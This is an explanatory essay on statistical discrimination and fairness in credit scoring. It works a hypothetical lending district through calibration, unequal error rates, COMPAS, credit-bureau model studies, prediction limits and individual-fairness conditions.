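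The same formula holds for default scores if we replace q with the outcome, which is 0 for a repayment and 1 for a default. In a calibrated group with base rate b, the average score is (1 − w)b among people who repay and (1 − w)b + w among people who default, where w is the variance of the scores divided by the variance of the outcomes. For the district's finer score, w is 0.21. The 800 people who would repay therefore have an average score of 15.8%, compared with 20% under the group-average score, and the 200 who would default have an average score of 36.9%.

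In Phelps's theory, the applicant's quality already exists when they take the test, and the only uncertainty comes from noise in the measurement. But whether a borrower will repay may still depend on a redundancy or an illness next year. So a borrower who had a score of 15.8% and repaid can't assume that better measurement would have brought the score down to zero.

### Leaving the group out of the model

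An obvious remedy is to forbid the lender to use the group mean. In Phelps's theory, if the two groups are equally large and the lender treats them as one population, equally good applicants will get the same estimate on average whichever group they come from. But the estimates will be too high for the 40 group and too low for the 60 group, so they will no longer be calibrated within groups.

This assumes that the signal is like an exam, whose result depends only on the applicant's quality and luck. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, considers a lender whose signal is itself a prediction, made from facts such as income and debt. If these facts account for the average difference between the groups, the score is already calibrated in both, and the lender would learn nothing more from group membership. But the average score of people with true ability q is again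 (1 − w) × a + w × q, where a is their group's mean. The group average has entered through the facts used to make the prediction. A reliable payer from a poor group often has a low income and few savings, like the other members, and so resembles people who default.

Reich shows the effect in a large American household survey. The outcome is whether people said they had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016, and the model predicts it from their assets, debts and monthly income two years earlier. It uses no information about education. Of people who had studied beyond high school, 93% had paid, compared with 89% of the rest. At every cut-off, the model approves a smaller share of the less educated group. This remains true when we count only the people who did pay, so a reliable payer with less education has a lower chance of approval than an equally reliable one with more. (Paying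 household bills is of course not quite the same as repaying a loan.)

Reich proves that reliable payers in a group with a lower repayment rate can be as likely to be approved as reliable payers in the other group only if the lower-rate group makes up a larger share of the people approved than of the people who would pay, or if the lender's predictions are more accurate for that group. Lowering the group's cut-off, as in affirmative action, can achieve the first. Reich prefers to achieve the second by collecting more data about the group, and calls this "affirmative information".

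In the survey, Reich adds data on household finances, food security, family structure and use of social programmes, but only for the less educated group. The mean squared error of that group's scores falls from 0.098 to 0.092. At many cut-offs this raises the approval rate of its reliable payers, though by less than affirmative action does. When Reich lets a profit-seeking lender choose new cut-offs in response, reliable payers in both groups do better with the extra data than with affirmative action, unless defaults cost the lender little. When cut-offs are low, more data can hurt the less educated group, because it spreads the scores out and pushes some people below the cut-off. The remedy is also uncomfortable because it requires poorer applicants to reveal more about themselves than anyone else.

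### Unequal error rates and COMPAS

A neighbouring district, also with 1,000 applicants, shows how this affects error rates. The lender scores these applicants on income and credit history alone, without recording where they live. Of the 1,000, 920 have a 5% risk of default and 80 have a 42.5% risk, so the base rate is 8%. The threshold is still a 10% risk.

| | Original district | Neighbouring district |
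|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 8% |
| Default rate at a score of 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Default rate at a score of 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 230 of 800 (28.75%) | 46 of 920 (5%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 30 of 200 (15%) | 46 of 80 (57.5%) |

A given score means the same risk of default in both districts, but people who would repay are nearly six times as likely to be refused a loan in the original district as in the neighbouring one. People who would default are much more likely to get a loan in the neighbouring district.

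This pattern became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. As Kleinberg and colleagues recount, one of the main charges was that it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Other analysts replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica compared people with the same outcome, while its critics compared people with the same score.

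Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem, discussed above, came out of this debate. Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no classifications, which we can derive by counting. Let b be a group's base rate, T the share of its defaulters whom the lender refuses, and P the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The false positive rate is then

T × (1 − P)/P × b/(1 − b).

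In the original district, the false positive rate is 0.85 × 1.353 × 0.25 = 28.75%. In both districts, 42.5% of the applicants the lender refuses would have defaulted (P). If two groups have the same P but different default rates (b), the lender can't refuse the same share of defaulters (T) in both groups and also have the same false positive rate in both, unless it makes no false positives or refuses nobody.

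The earlier forecasts for a rainy city and a sunny one show the extreme case. Someone who cancels an outing whenever the chance of rain is above 50% will cancel on both of city A's sunny days and on none of city B's eight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates don't necessarily indicate discrimination where outcomes are hard to predict. They think even the best possible probabilities, given the available information, would probably produce unequal rates.

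That is a reason not to infer discrimination from unequal error rates, but they don't rule it out either. Suppose the lender scores each applicant at their district's base rate. It will refuse everyone in the original district and approve everyone in the neighbouring one, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. With the finer score they are 28.75% and 5%. The lender could have avoided most of the gap by using information it already had.

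*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* makes the connection between accuracy and these gaps exact. The identity holds for a yes-or-no outcome and any score that is calibrated over the whole population. Call the difference in default rates between two groups, among people with the same score, miscalibration. Call the difference in average scores, among people with the same outcome, imbalance. Both are weighted averages, which give most weight to scores and outcomes that are common and occur in both groups. For the two districts, the identity is

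miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (D − R),

where D is the original district's share of all the defaulters and R is its share of all the people who repay. Here D is 200/280, or 71.4%, and R is 800/1,720, or 46.5%. These shares don't depend on the score, so only greater accuracy can reduce the total.

| Score | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% for everyone | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.0300 |
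| Each district's base rate | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.0291 |
| Finer score | 0 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 |

Giving everyone the overall default rate of 14% as their score treats the districts identically, but it matches neither district's actual rate. Using each district's own rate fixes this but creates an imbalance nearly as large. Only the income and credit data reduce total unfairness much. The paper finds the same pattern in the COMPAS data, where total unfairness shrinks as models use more features. Methods designed to reduce one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and when they made predictions less accurate, they also increased the total.

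The paper's name for this total, the "total unfairness budget", overstates what it measures. Differences in opposite directions can cancel, as the paper acknowledges, and the identity covers only gaps between groups. If both districts were like the original one, the lender would refuse 460 people who would have repaid, but the total would be zero.

### Whether this is discrimination

Much of this is not discrimination between groups as Aigner and Cain define it. They say that employers discriminate against a group if its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity. An employer who pays all workers their estimated productivity pays each group, on average, what it produces. Aigner and Cain also say that if white workers really were more productive on average, equal pay for equal test results would discriminate against them.

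They concede that discrimination within a group "is inevitable", because no test is perfect and workers of equal ability will get different results. Suppose an employer pays all college graduates the same wage, equal to their average productivity. The most productive graduates are paid less than they produce and the least productive are paid more, but nobody would conclude that the employer is biased against graduates.

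The economist Lester Thurow had defined statistical discrimination more broadly, as judging someone on the average characteristics of their groups rather than on their own. Aigner and Cain call this definition meaningless until we know whether the averages are correct and what counts as a person's own characteristic. An employer can interpret a test result only by knowing how other people with that result have performed, even though the result seems to belong to the applicant. Aigner and Cain also ask whether statistical discrimination would end only when the employer knew everything relevant about a person.

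This is the reference class problem again, and the objection seems right up to a point. If relying on data about other people is discrimination, every prediction discriminates. But that doesn't make a test result equivalent to a group mean. In the example, an applicant who improves by ten points can expect her estimate to rise by six, but nothing she does will noticeably change her group's mean. Whether that makes using the mean unfair is a moral question that economics can't settle.

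Aigner and Cain conclude that if Black workers have lower average ability because of worse schooling, then at every level of ability they will earn less on average than white workers. They attribute the discrimination to schools rather than the labour market, but still call the result "profoundly disturbing". They take some consolation in the fact that employers learn more about workers over time, which raises w.

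### Averages that employers create or get wrong

So far the group mean has been a fact that the employer discovers. Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1973 that employers may help create it. As Fang and Moro explain, Phelps assumes that groups differ from the start, whereas in Arrow's theory identical groups can become different because employers expect them to. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed this idea in a 1993 model in which workers decide whether to pay for training. The cost varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups. Employers can't see who has trained, only each worker's group and an imperfect test result.

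In an invented example, trained workers pass a test 30% of the time and untrained workers fail it 60% of the time. All other results are unclear. A job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of training is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Employers hire anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

Employers believe that 60% of group A are trained. Someone in A with an unclear result then has a 72% chance of being trained, so employers hire them. Training raises a worker's chance of a job from 40% to 100%, which is worth 60, so the 60% of workers whose training costs are below 60 decide to train. Employers believe that 30% of group B are trained. Someone in B with an unclear result then has a 43% chance of being trained, so employers reject them. Training raises a B worker's chance of a job from zero to only 30%, so 30% of B workers train.

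The employers are right about both groups, yet a trained worker in A is certain of a job and an identical worker in B has a 30% chance. The 43% estimate is perfectly calibrated, so comparing it with outcomes would not reveal that the employers' own expectations keep it low. A single employer could not profitably break the pattern by hiring people from B with unclear results, since most of them are untrained. Onuchic points out that workers in B and their employers would all be better off if they could jointly move to the better outcome, and that group A would lose nothing. This kind of statistical discrimination is therefore inefficient, even though every employer acts sensibly. Fang and Moro report that a temporary hiring quota might bring about the move, but that in most models inequality can also persist under a quota. One reason is that employers may meet the quota by lowering their standard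 for B, which can weaken the incentive to train.

An employer or lender may also be wrong about the group's average. If a lender believes the mean is m when it is a, every estimate is off by (1 − w)(m − a). With w = 0.6, a lender who thinks the mean is 40 when it is 60 takes eight points off every member's estimate, even for members who are below average. These estimates are no longer calibrated. Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last, because competitors with better information would do better business.

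Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed discrimination research in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that only 6.7% of the papers allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. This matters because mistaken beliefs about a group can look like prejudice against it. In their experiment, some participants answered a series of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw profiles of 20 of these workers and said how much they would pay to hire each. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would conclude that they disliked Americans. But when asked, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans had done much worse. After they learned how each group had actually performed, they adjusted their offers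 to new workers in the direction of those results.

Real employers and lenders may never get such a correction. Bohren and colleagues note that false beliefs can survive where decisions bring little feedback, and a lender who refuses everyone in a district gets none. A calibration check would expose the mistake only if the lender had made some loans there.

Better information about individuals reduces the weight on the group mean, which can reduce the harm from a wrong belief about that mean. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) shows that better information raises the average pay of a group that employers underrate, provided that more skilled workers are better at every task and higher signals indicate greater skill. If employers overrate a group, better information may lower its average pay.

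More information about individuals can nevertheless widen the gap between two equally skilled groups, because it also changes how employers treat people. Suppose a lender wrongly believes that two identical groups have means of 60 and 40, and again approves applicants whose estimates are above 62. With no information about individuals, it refuses everyone, so there is no gap. With a reliability of 0.6 and the same spread of quality as before, an applicant of quality 70 has a 66% chance of approval in the first group and 34% in the second, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap falls to eight points only when reliability reaches 0.9.

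## How far better data can separate people in the same group

Most real lenders know more about their applicants than the district's lender does when it uses the group-average score. Private companies called credit bureaus keep files on the debts and payments of most American adults, and lenders buy scores based on these files. Many people with poor scores will still repay. A lender could recognise some of them as low risk with a better model or more facts, but how many depends on how much either would improve its predictions.

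### A better model of the same files

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used American credit score with their own machine-learning model. They had data on one million households from the credit bureau Experian and used only information the law allows in a credit score. Like the standard score, their model predicts whether someone will be at least 90 days late on any debt within the next two years. They trained it on files from one quarter and tested it on files from two years later. The model's AUC was 0.906, against 0.856 for the standard score.

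Lenders sort borrowers into five bands, from Deep Subprime (the riskiest) through Subprime, Near Prime and Prime to Super Prime. Albanesi and Vamossy cut their model's ranking into five bands of the same sizes and found that it put 41% of borrowers in a different band than the standard score did. The share was 47% for Subprime borrowers and 70% for Near Prime ones. The 70% figure exaggerates how much the two rankings differ, because Near Prime holds only 14% of borrowers and a modest change in rank is enough to move someone out of it.

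Borrowers' later behavior is better evidence that the model had found real differences. The table applies the study's percentages to 1,000 people whose standard scores are in the Subprime range.

| Band in the new model | Borrowers | Default rate | Default | Don't default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Subprime | 147 | 92.5% | 136 | 11 |
| Subprime | 527 | 48.3% | 254 | 273 |
| Near Prime | 225 | 17.1% | 38 | 186 |
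| Prime or Super Prime | 101 | 8.2% | 8 | 93 |

Of the 563 people who don't default, the model moves 279, about half, to a better band, using facts that were already in their files. It leaves another 273 in the Subprime band, alongside 254 people who do default. How many of the 563 would get a loan depends on the lender's threshold. A lender that refuses everyone with a risk above 10%, as in the district, would approve roughly the people in the last row of the table, who include only a sixth of the 563.

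Both scores do better because the study's definition of default includes people who are already 90 days late and stay late. In this sample, 85% of people in default in one quarter were still in default in the next. Predicting who will fall behind for the first time is harder.

The standard score does worst for people with low incomes. Among the poorest fifth, its AUC is 0.735, compared with 0.855 for the new model. The new model also does better among people under 30 (0.881 against 0.824) and in areas where most residents are Black or Hispanic (0.881 against 0.802). It ranks low-income people who didn't default about six percentiles higher than the standard score does, which Albanesi and Vamossy equate to 33 points on the standard score's scale of 300 to 850.

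They think the standard score gives too much weight to things that young and poor people tend to lack. According to the industry, the length of someone's credit history explains 15% of the variation in scores, and new credit and the mix of credit types explain 10% each. In the new model, these shares are 8%, 5% and 5%. But in a smaller sample matched to mortgage records, which show each borrower's race, Black and Hispanic borrowers lost about one percentile relative to others under the new model.

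### Thin files and spotless records

A better model can't use facts that nobody has recorded. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied American mortgage applicants, including those lenders had refused. A refused applicant has no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. By this measure, the AUC of a commercial score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

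The gap in accuracy seems to come mainly from minority applicants having less credit history in their files. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson also built their own models to test whether the scoring method was at fault. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority borrowers more weight in the training data, hardly changed the gap.

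Differences in the number of accounts, the length of the record, past defaults and types of credit explain about half of that gap. Most of the rest is among people who have never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans didn't help. Poorer and minority workers may have less stable incomes, which would make their first default depend more on events that haven't happened yet.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others. They compared the results with the decisions of a lender who knows each applicant's exact probability of default but not who will default. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by eight percentage points from about 35%, an increase equal to about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from people whom that lender would also have approved.

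For low-income applicants, equally precise scores raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because they also identified people the lender should have refused. The statistical evidence for this estimate is weaker. More precise scores don't change how many people in the group are good risks.

Albanesi and Vamossy say their results contradict Blattner and Nelson, because their model is nearly as accurate for thin files as for thick ones. The two studies may disagree less than that suggests. Blattner and Nelson looked only at mortgage applicants, and their own models were about as accurate as the commercial score, so they couldn't show what a much better model would do. Albanesi and Vamossy's model, though better, is still less accurate for the poorest fifth than for everybody else (0.855 against 0.908). Both teams expect that more informative data about these groups would help. But people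 build up a credit file mainly by borrowing, which is hard after a lender has refused them.

A long record helps people who always pay. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit files of over 25 million Americans to census and tax records. Among people with no serious late payment in the four years after they were scored, Black borrowers had scores 71 points lower on average than white borrowers. Among people with no late payments at all between 1997 and 2020, the difference in 2012 was about 13 points. So most of the 71 points seems to come from people who had paid late in the past but have since kept up. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that the racial gap among people with spotless records is over 30 points at age 25 and less than half that by middle age.

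The same scores are miscalibrated in favour of Black borrowers, because they understate how often those borrowers fall behind. At a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers aged 35 to 42 and 47% of white ones were seriously late on a debt within four years. Even so, Black borrowers who repay have lower scores than white borrowers who repay. Bakker and colleagues found similar results when they scored the files in other ways, so they attribute the results to the information in the files rather than the formula. If a better score captured the whole difference in late payments, it could help reliable Black borrowers while lowering the group's average score, and the average gap between Black and white borrowers would grow.

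### Profitable applicants who default

A lender can also predict default well and still refuse people it would have profited from. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied 45,507 first-time applicants to a British lender that makes small loans at an average interest rate of 663% a year. Each branch assigned applicants in rotation to loan examiners, who approved or refused the loans. (Immigrants went to examiners of their own nationality.) Some examiners were stricter than others, so whether a borderline applicant got a loan depended partly on luck.

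This made it possible to estimate the profit on borderline applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If examiners apply the same standard to everybody, borderline applicants from different groups should be equally profitable. But borderline immigrants brought in £570 more than borderline applicants born in Britain, nearly four times as much. Borderline older applicants brought in £347 more than borderline younger ones. There was no difference between men and women.

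The examiners' pay explains this better than prejudice does. They earned a bonus for making loans and lost some of it if borrowers defaulted in the first few months. The study finds no bias against immigrants or older applicants when decisions are judged by early defaults. But most of the lender's profit came from customers who topped up their loans over the next year or two. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit. A computer model that ranked applicants by long-run profit would have earned the lender about 21% more per applicant.

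These applicants were profitable for the lender despite a high risk of default, so they don't belong among the low-risk people whom a better score would help. Of the first loans that this lender made, 35% ended in default, yet the lender still made an average of £267 per borrower. Because the borrowers themselves paid that profit, Dobbie and colleagues' figures can't show whether the people refused were worse off.

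### Scoring people by whom they know

Banks have other data that might distinguish between people with the same credit score. Tobback and Martens (2019), in *Retail credit scoring using fine-grained payment data*, used 183 million payments to predict which of 2.6 million borrowers at a large European bank would default in 2015. One of their methods looks only at the other borrowers with whom a client has exchanged money. It counts the months, out of five, in which the client exchanged money with each of these contacts. If N is the total for all contacts and D is the total for contacts who defaulted, the client's score is

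(D + 2 × 0.009) / (N + 2).

The 0.009 is the default rate in the training data and also the score of a client with no contacts. Suppose a client exchanges money with only one contact, in all five months, and that contact defaults. The client's score is 5.018/7, or 72%. If the client also exchanges money every month with someone who doesn't default, the score falls to 5.018/12, or 42%. The client's income, savings and record of repaying debts don't affect the score.

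Among clients linked to at least one defaulter, 52% defaulted, compared with 0.8% of all clients. But 48% of these clients did not default, so a bank that refused them all would be wrong about nearly half. The bank could identify this group only because it had payment data. Someone who sends money every month to a brother who defaulted would now get the same risk estimate as everyone else linked to a defaulter.

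The 52% probably also overstates what a bank could achieve. All the clients were in good standing at the end of 2014, so the contacts' defaults happened in 2015 too. A bank scoring clients at the start of that year could not have known about them. Tobback and Martens acknowledge that a test on a later period would have been better. Some of the linked clients may be couples or business partners who ran into the same difficulty.

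Adding the payment data to the bank's own ratings doubled the number of defaulters found among the 1% of clients with the highest scores. But Tobback and Martens worry that customers who learn of the method will avoid dealing with people who look poor. They also expect the method to help some of those people, who could use their payment records to apply for loans at other banks.

Lenders could also use information about a borrower's parents. Bakker and colleagues found that the rate of later delinquency differed by about 44 percentage points between people whose parents had the lowest and the highest credit scores, even after adjusting for the income and wealth of both generations. Using parents' scores would separate borrowers whose own credit files are identical, but it would also give a careful borrower a worse score because her parents had paid late.

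### The limits of predicting life outcomes

Researchers have found it hard to predict what will happen to individual people, even with far more information than a lender has. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers used data on American children and their families from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best models reached only about 0.2, and many of their predictions stayed close to the average. The best models did only modestly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

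For comparison, the district's finer score, which leaves the 230 refused, has an R² of 0.21.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns against concluding from the Challenge that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, since larger samples and more informative facts might have given better results. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, later used the same survey to try to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more predictable than others. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate models usually did little better than an extremely simple method. This shows that the Challenge's poor results were not due to its choice of six outcomes, but the new study had data on only 2,121 families.

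A Dutch competition removed that limitation. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used official records covering about six million people. The best model based on these records identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out had one. A large language model adapted to the task did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. Adding more people to the data made little difference beyond about 100,000.

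Other teams used a survey of only 1,382 people, which included a question about whether and when they wanted children. The best survey model identified 66% of those who had a child, and 91% of its positive predictions were right. Having a child was more common in the survey sample, which made the task easier, but after adjusting for this the survey model still did no worse than the one with millions of records. Much of its success came from the question about wanting children. A lender could hardly use a similar question, since nearly every applicant would say they intend to repay.

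Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurate any prediction could be. They simulated a population in which age, partnership, intentions and biological chance decide who has a child. The F1 score combines the two percentages given above and is 1 for perfect predictions. A model given everything except the chance events would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, while the real models reached 0.76. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains only part of the error.

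The estimated ceiling is a reason to doubt the earlier proposal to attribute errors to chance if every good model makes them. The five best models based on official records all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Some of these births were no doubt accidents of timing, but the ceiling suggests that many were predictable in principle from facts the records don't contain.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey behind the Challenge to find out why the predictions had failed. They conclude that many life outcomes will likely remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Default is probably easier to predict than most such outcomes, because people who fall behind on their debts tend to stay behind.

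### The 570 and the 230 in American credit files

The district resembles the borrowers in Albanesi and Vamossy's sample quite closely. In the table, the safer group of Americans is everyone whose standard score falls in the Prime or Super Prime band.

| Per 1,000 people | District | American borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Default overall | 200 | 184 |
| Safer group | 600, of whom 5% default | 599, of whom 4% default |
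| Riskier group | 400, of whom 42.5% default | 401, of whom 40% default |
| Safer group, don't default | 570 | 575 |
| Riskier group, don't default | 230 | 241 |

These are people with credit files rather than loan applicants, and some were already behind on their debts, so a lender would find it harder to separate its own applicants by risk. Still, an ordinary credit score can do for most Americans what the finer score does for the 570. A lender that ignored such scores and gave everyone the average risk of 18% would overlook facts it could easily obtain.

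The 241 are the people in the standard score's riskier group who don't default. The machine-learning model moves 59 of them, about a quarter, into the safer group. So some of the people who correspond to the 230 are low risk when judged on more information, or at least on a better use of the same information. The other 182 stay in the riskier group. Some of them might look safer if their files contained more information, while others may have avoided default only because they didn't lose their job.

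Since the bands keep their sizes, the model also has to move 64 people from the safer group to the riskier one. Of these, 11 default, a rate of 17% compared with 4% for the safer group as a whole. A lender with a 10% threshold would have good reason to refuse all 64, but 53 of them would not have defaulted and would have got loans under the standard score.

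## Fairness as treating similar people similarly

Another way to judge a lender is to compare how it treats different applicants, without waiting to see who repays. If two applicants are alike in everything that matters for a loan, it seems unfair to approve one and refuse the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this idea into a formal condition, which computer scientists call individual fairness.

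The condition uses two measures of distance. The first, d(x, y), is how different two people x and y are for the task in question, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. The people who work on this call d the metric. The second, D, is how differently the decision-maker treats them. If M(x) stands for person x's chances of each possible outcome, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

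In words, the difference in treatment may not exceed the difference between the people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the simplest choice for D, the measure of difference in treatment, is the gap between the two people's chances of approval.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example with two college applicants. They went to the same high school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If family wealth is irrelevant to admission, the distance between them might be 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance and the poorer one 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

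A sharp cut-off would break the condition. Applicants with default risks of 9.9% and 10.1% hardly differ, but a lender with a 10% threshold approves one and refuses the other. Dwork and colleagues therefore apply the condition to people's chances and let the decision-maker use a lottery, so that those chances can change gradually. Fleisher mentions a similar objection to strict consistency from two other writers, who say it would rule out a minimum driving age.

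This condition can disadvantage low-risk applicants. Suppose that in the district, d is the difference in default risk. The 600 safer applicants and the 400 riskier ones differ in risk by 37.5 percentage points, so their chances of approval can differ by at most that much. The most profitable policy within that limit is to refuse all the riskier applicants and give each safer one a 37.5% chance of approval. The lender would then earn 11.25 loan values instead of 30 and turn away about 375 safer applicants, each with a 5% risk of default. Dwork and colleagues advise scaling the metric so that very different people are at a distance close to 1, which would let the lender approve all 600. Someone must still decide how large a difference in risk counts as very different. Dwork and colleagues would have a regulator or a civil rights organisation decide this and publish the metric, and let the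 lender choose any policy that meets the condition.

### Equal approval rates that hide unfair choices

Dwork and colleagues wanted a stronger fairness requirement than statistical parity, which requires each outcome to go to the same share of every group. A decision-maker can achieve parity and still choose the wrong people. If the most talented members of a minority tend to study engineering while the most talented members of the majority go into finance, an employer that recruits economists from both groups will miss the best minority candidates, even if it hires equal shares of each group. A malicious employer might pick weak minority candidates and later cite their failures as a reason not to hire other members of the minority. An advertiser might show an offer to equal shares of both groups, but choose minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who aren't.

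A lender could build up a bad record for the district in the same way. Suppose it must approve 60% of applicants in both this district and the neighbouring one. In the neighbouring district, it approves 600 of the 920 safer applicants. In the original district, it approves all 400 riskier applicants and only 200 of the 600 safer ones. Approval rates are equal, but 180 borrowers in the original district will default, compared with 30 in the other. The Lipschitz condition forbids this because applicants with the same 5% risk are at a distance of zero and must therefore have the same chance of a loan, but here that chance is 65% in the neighbouring district and 33% in the original one.

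### Why a score of 20% for everyone passes

The condition doesn't protect low-risk applicants from being given the group-average score, because it limits how differently the lender can treat similar people but doesn't require the lender to treat different people differently. If everyone's score is 20%, any two scores differ by zero, which can't exceed the distance between two people on any metric.

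Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically always meets the condition, and they rely on the decision-maker's interests to produce something better. In the district, this works only while the finer score is worth its cost to the lender. Otherwise, the condition does not help the 570 low-risk applicants who would repay.

Fleisher uses similar cases to argue that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. In one, a college rejects every applicant. In another, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's score by the same large amount. One could reply that these policies are bad without being unfair. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, notes that rejecting everybody needn't disadvantage any group. Fleisher answers that we wouldn't correct a capable applicant who called the rejection unfair. The 570 could make the same complaint, since the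 lender has no good reason to refuse them, even though it has favoured nobody over them.

The condition rules out more when there are two districts, provided the metric uses the fuller information. If the lender scores everyone at their own district's base rate, an applicant with a 5% risk gets a score of 20% in one district and 8% in the other, which breaks the condition. But the lender can comply by giving everyone the overall default rate of 14%. At a threshold of 10%, it would then refuse all 2,000 people. The low-risk applicants in the original district would be no better off, and everyone in the neighbouring district would lose their loans.

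A poor metric makes things worse. If it is based only on postal codes, the distance between any two applicants from the district is zero. The condition then requires the lender to give them all the same score and forbids a finer score that would tell them apart.

The Lipschitz condition requires consistency, meaning that similar people are treated similarly, but the 570 want accuracy, meaning scores that match their own risk. Räz stresses that the condition makes no reference to outcomes. If distance is the difference in risk, accurate scores satisfy the condition, but so can scores that are all wrong. An applicant who complains of inconsistency has to find a similar person who was treated better, and the lender can settle the complaint by treating that person worse. Consistency does not help the 230 who would repay despite a 42.5% risk, because the condition requires the lender to treat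 them like the 170 who will default.

### Ranking people by risk

One way to exclude the uniform score is to add the opposite requirement, that the difference in treatment be no smaller than the difference between the people. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, calls this the inverse Lipschitz condition and finds it at least as compelling as the original. If women reoffend much less often than men, for instance, it would be unfair to predict similar rates for both.

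Together, the two conditions require the scores of the district's safer and riskier applicants to differ by exactly 37.5 points. The table shows some strange possibilities that remain. Distance is again the difference in risk, and the lender refuses anyone with a score above 10%.

| Score of the 600 / the 400 | Similar people treated similarly | Different people treated differently | Nobody ranked below a riskier person | Calibrated | Approved |
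|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| 25% / 62.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
| 42.5% / 5% | Yes | Yes | No | No | The 400 |
| 5% / 42.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The 600 |

Few lenders would reverse the whole ranking, because they would lose a great deal of money, but Räz shows that reversing a small part of it can keep most of the accuracy. For example, an employer who scores job applicants, with higher scores being better, could reverse the order of everyone between 0.5 and 0.6 and subtract 0.2 from every score above 0.6. An applicant with 0.6 would fall to 0.4, below someone who had 0.5 and keeps it. No two scores would move further apart, so the Lipschitz condition would still hold. If one group has many members between 0.5 and 0.6, it is likely to suffer most. Räz recommends also requiring that scores preserve people's order.

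*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness solely by how people are ranked. For example, a worse mortgage applicant must never be favoured over a better one, even while the algorithm is still learning who is better. This rules out the reversed scores but allows the uniform one, because giving everyone the same score favours nobody. The rule would help the 570 only if it also required a better score for the less risky of any two applicants.

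The stricter rule requires knowing which of two applicants is less risky. A lender who has only postal codes can't apply it within the district, because all 1,000 applicants look equally risky. Past records also give only limited help, because they show whether each borrower repaid but not how likely they were to repay. In *Learning from Outcomes*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues study how to use such yes-or-no records to rank people by their probability of success.

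Learning the order can also lead to large losses. Joseph and colleagues study an algorithm that learns about applicants only by choosing them, much as a lender learns who repays only by lending. The algorithm may not favour either of two applicants until it can tell them apart. They prove that this restriction can slow learning a great deal and, in the worst case, make the losses during learning exponentially larger. Their definition also assumes that applicants' groups are already known, according to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), which describes later versions without this assumption. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires the order to hold for every possible kind of case throughout the learning period, because a guarantee about averages can miss bad treatment of rare cases, which may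 well include unusually safe members of risky groups.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, start from the fact that nobody observes merit directly. Under their rule, if A's merit has, for example, a 70% probability of equaling or exceeding B's, then A must do no worse than B at least 70% of the time. If one applicant has a grade average of 3.9 and another has 3.8, the difference is weak evidence that the first has more merit, so always ranking the first applicant higher would be very unfair.

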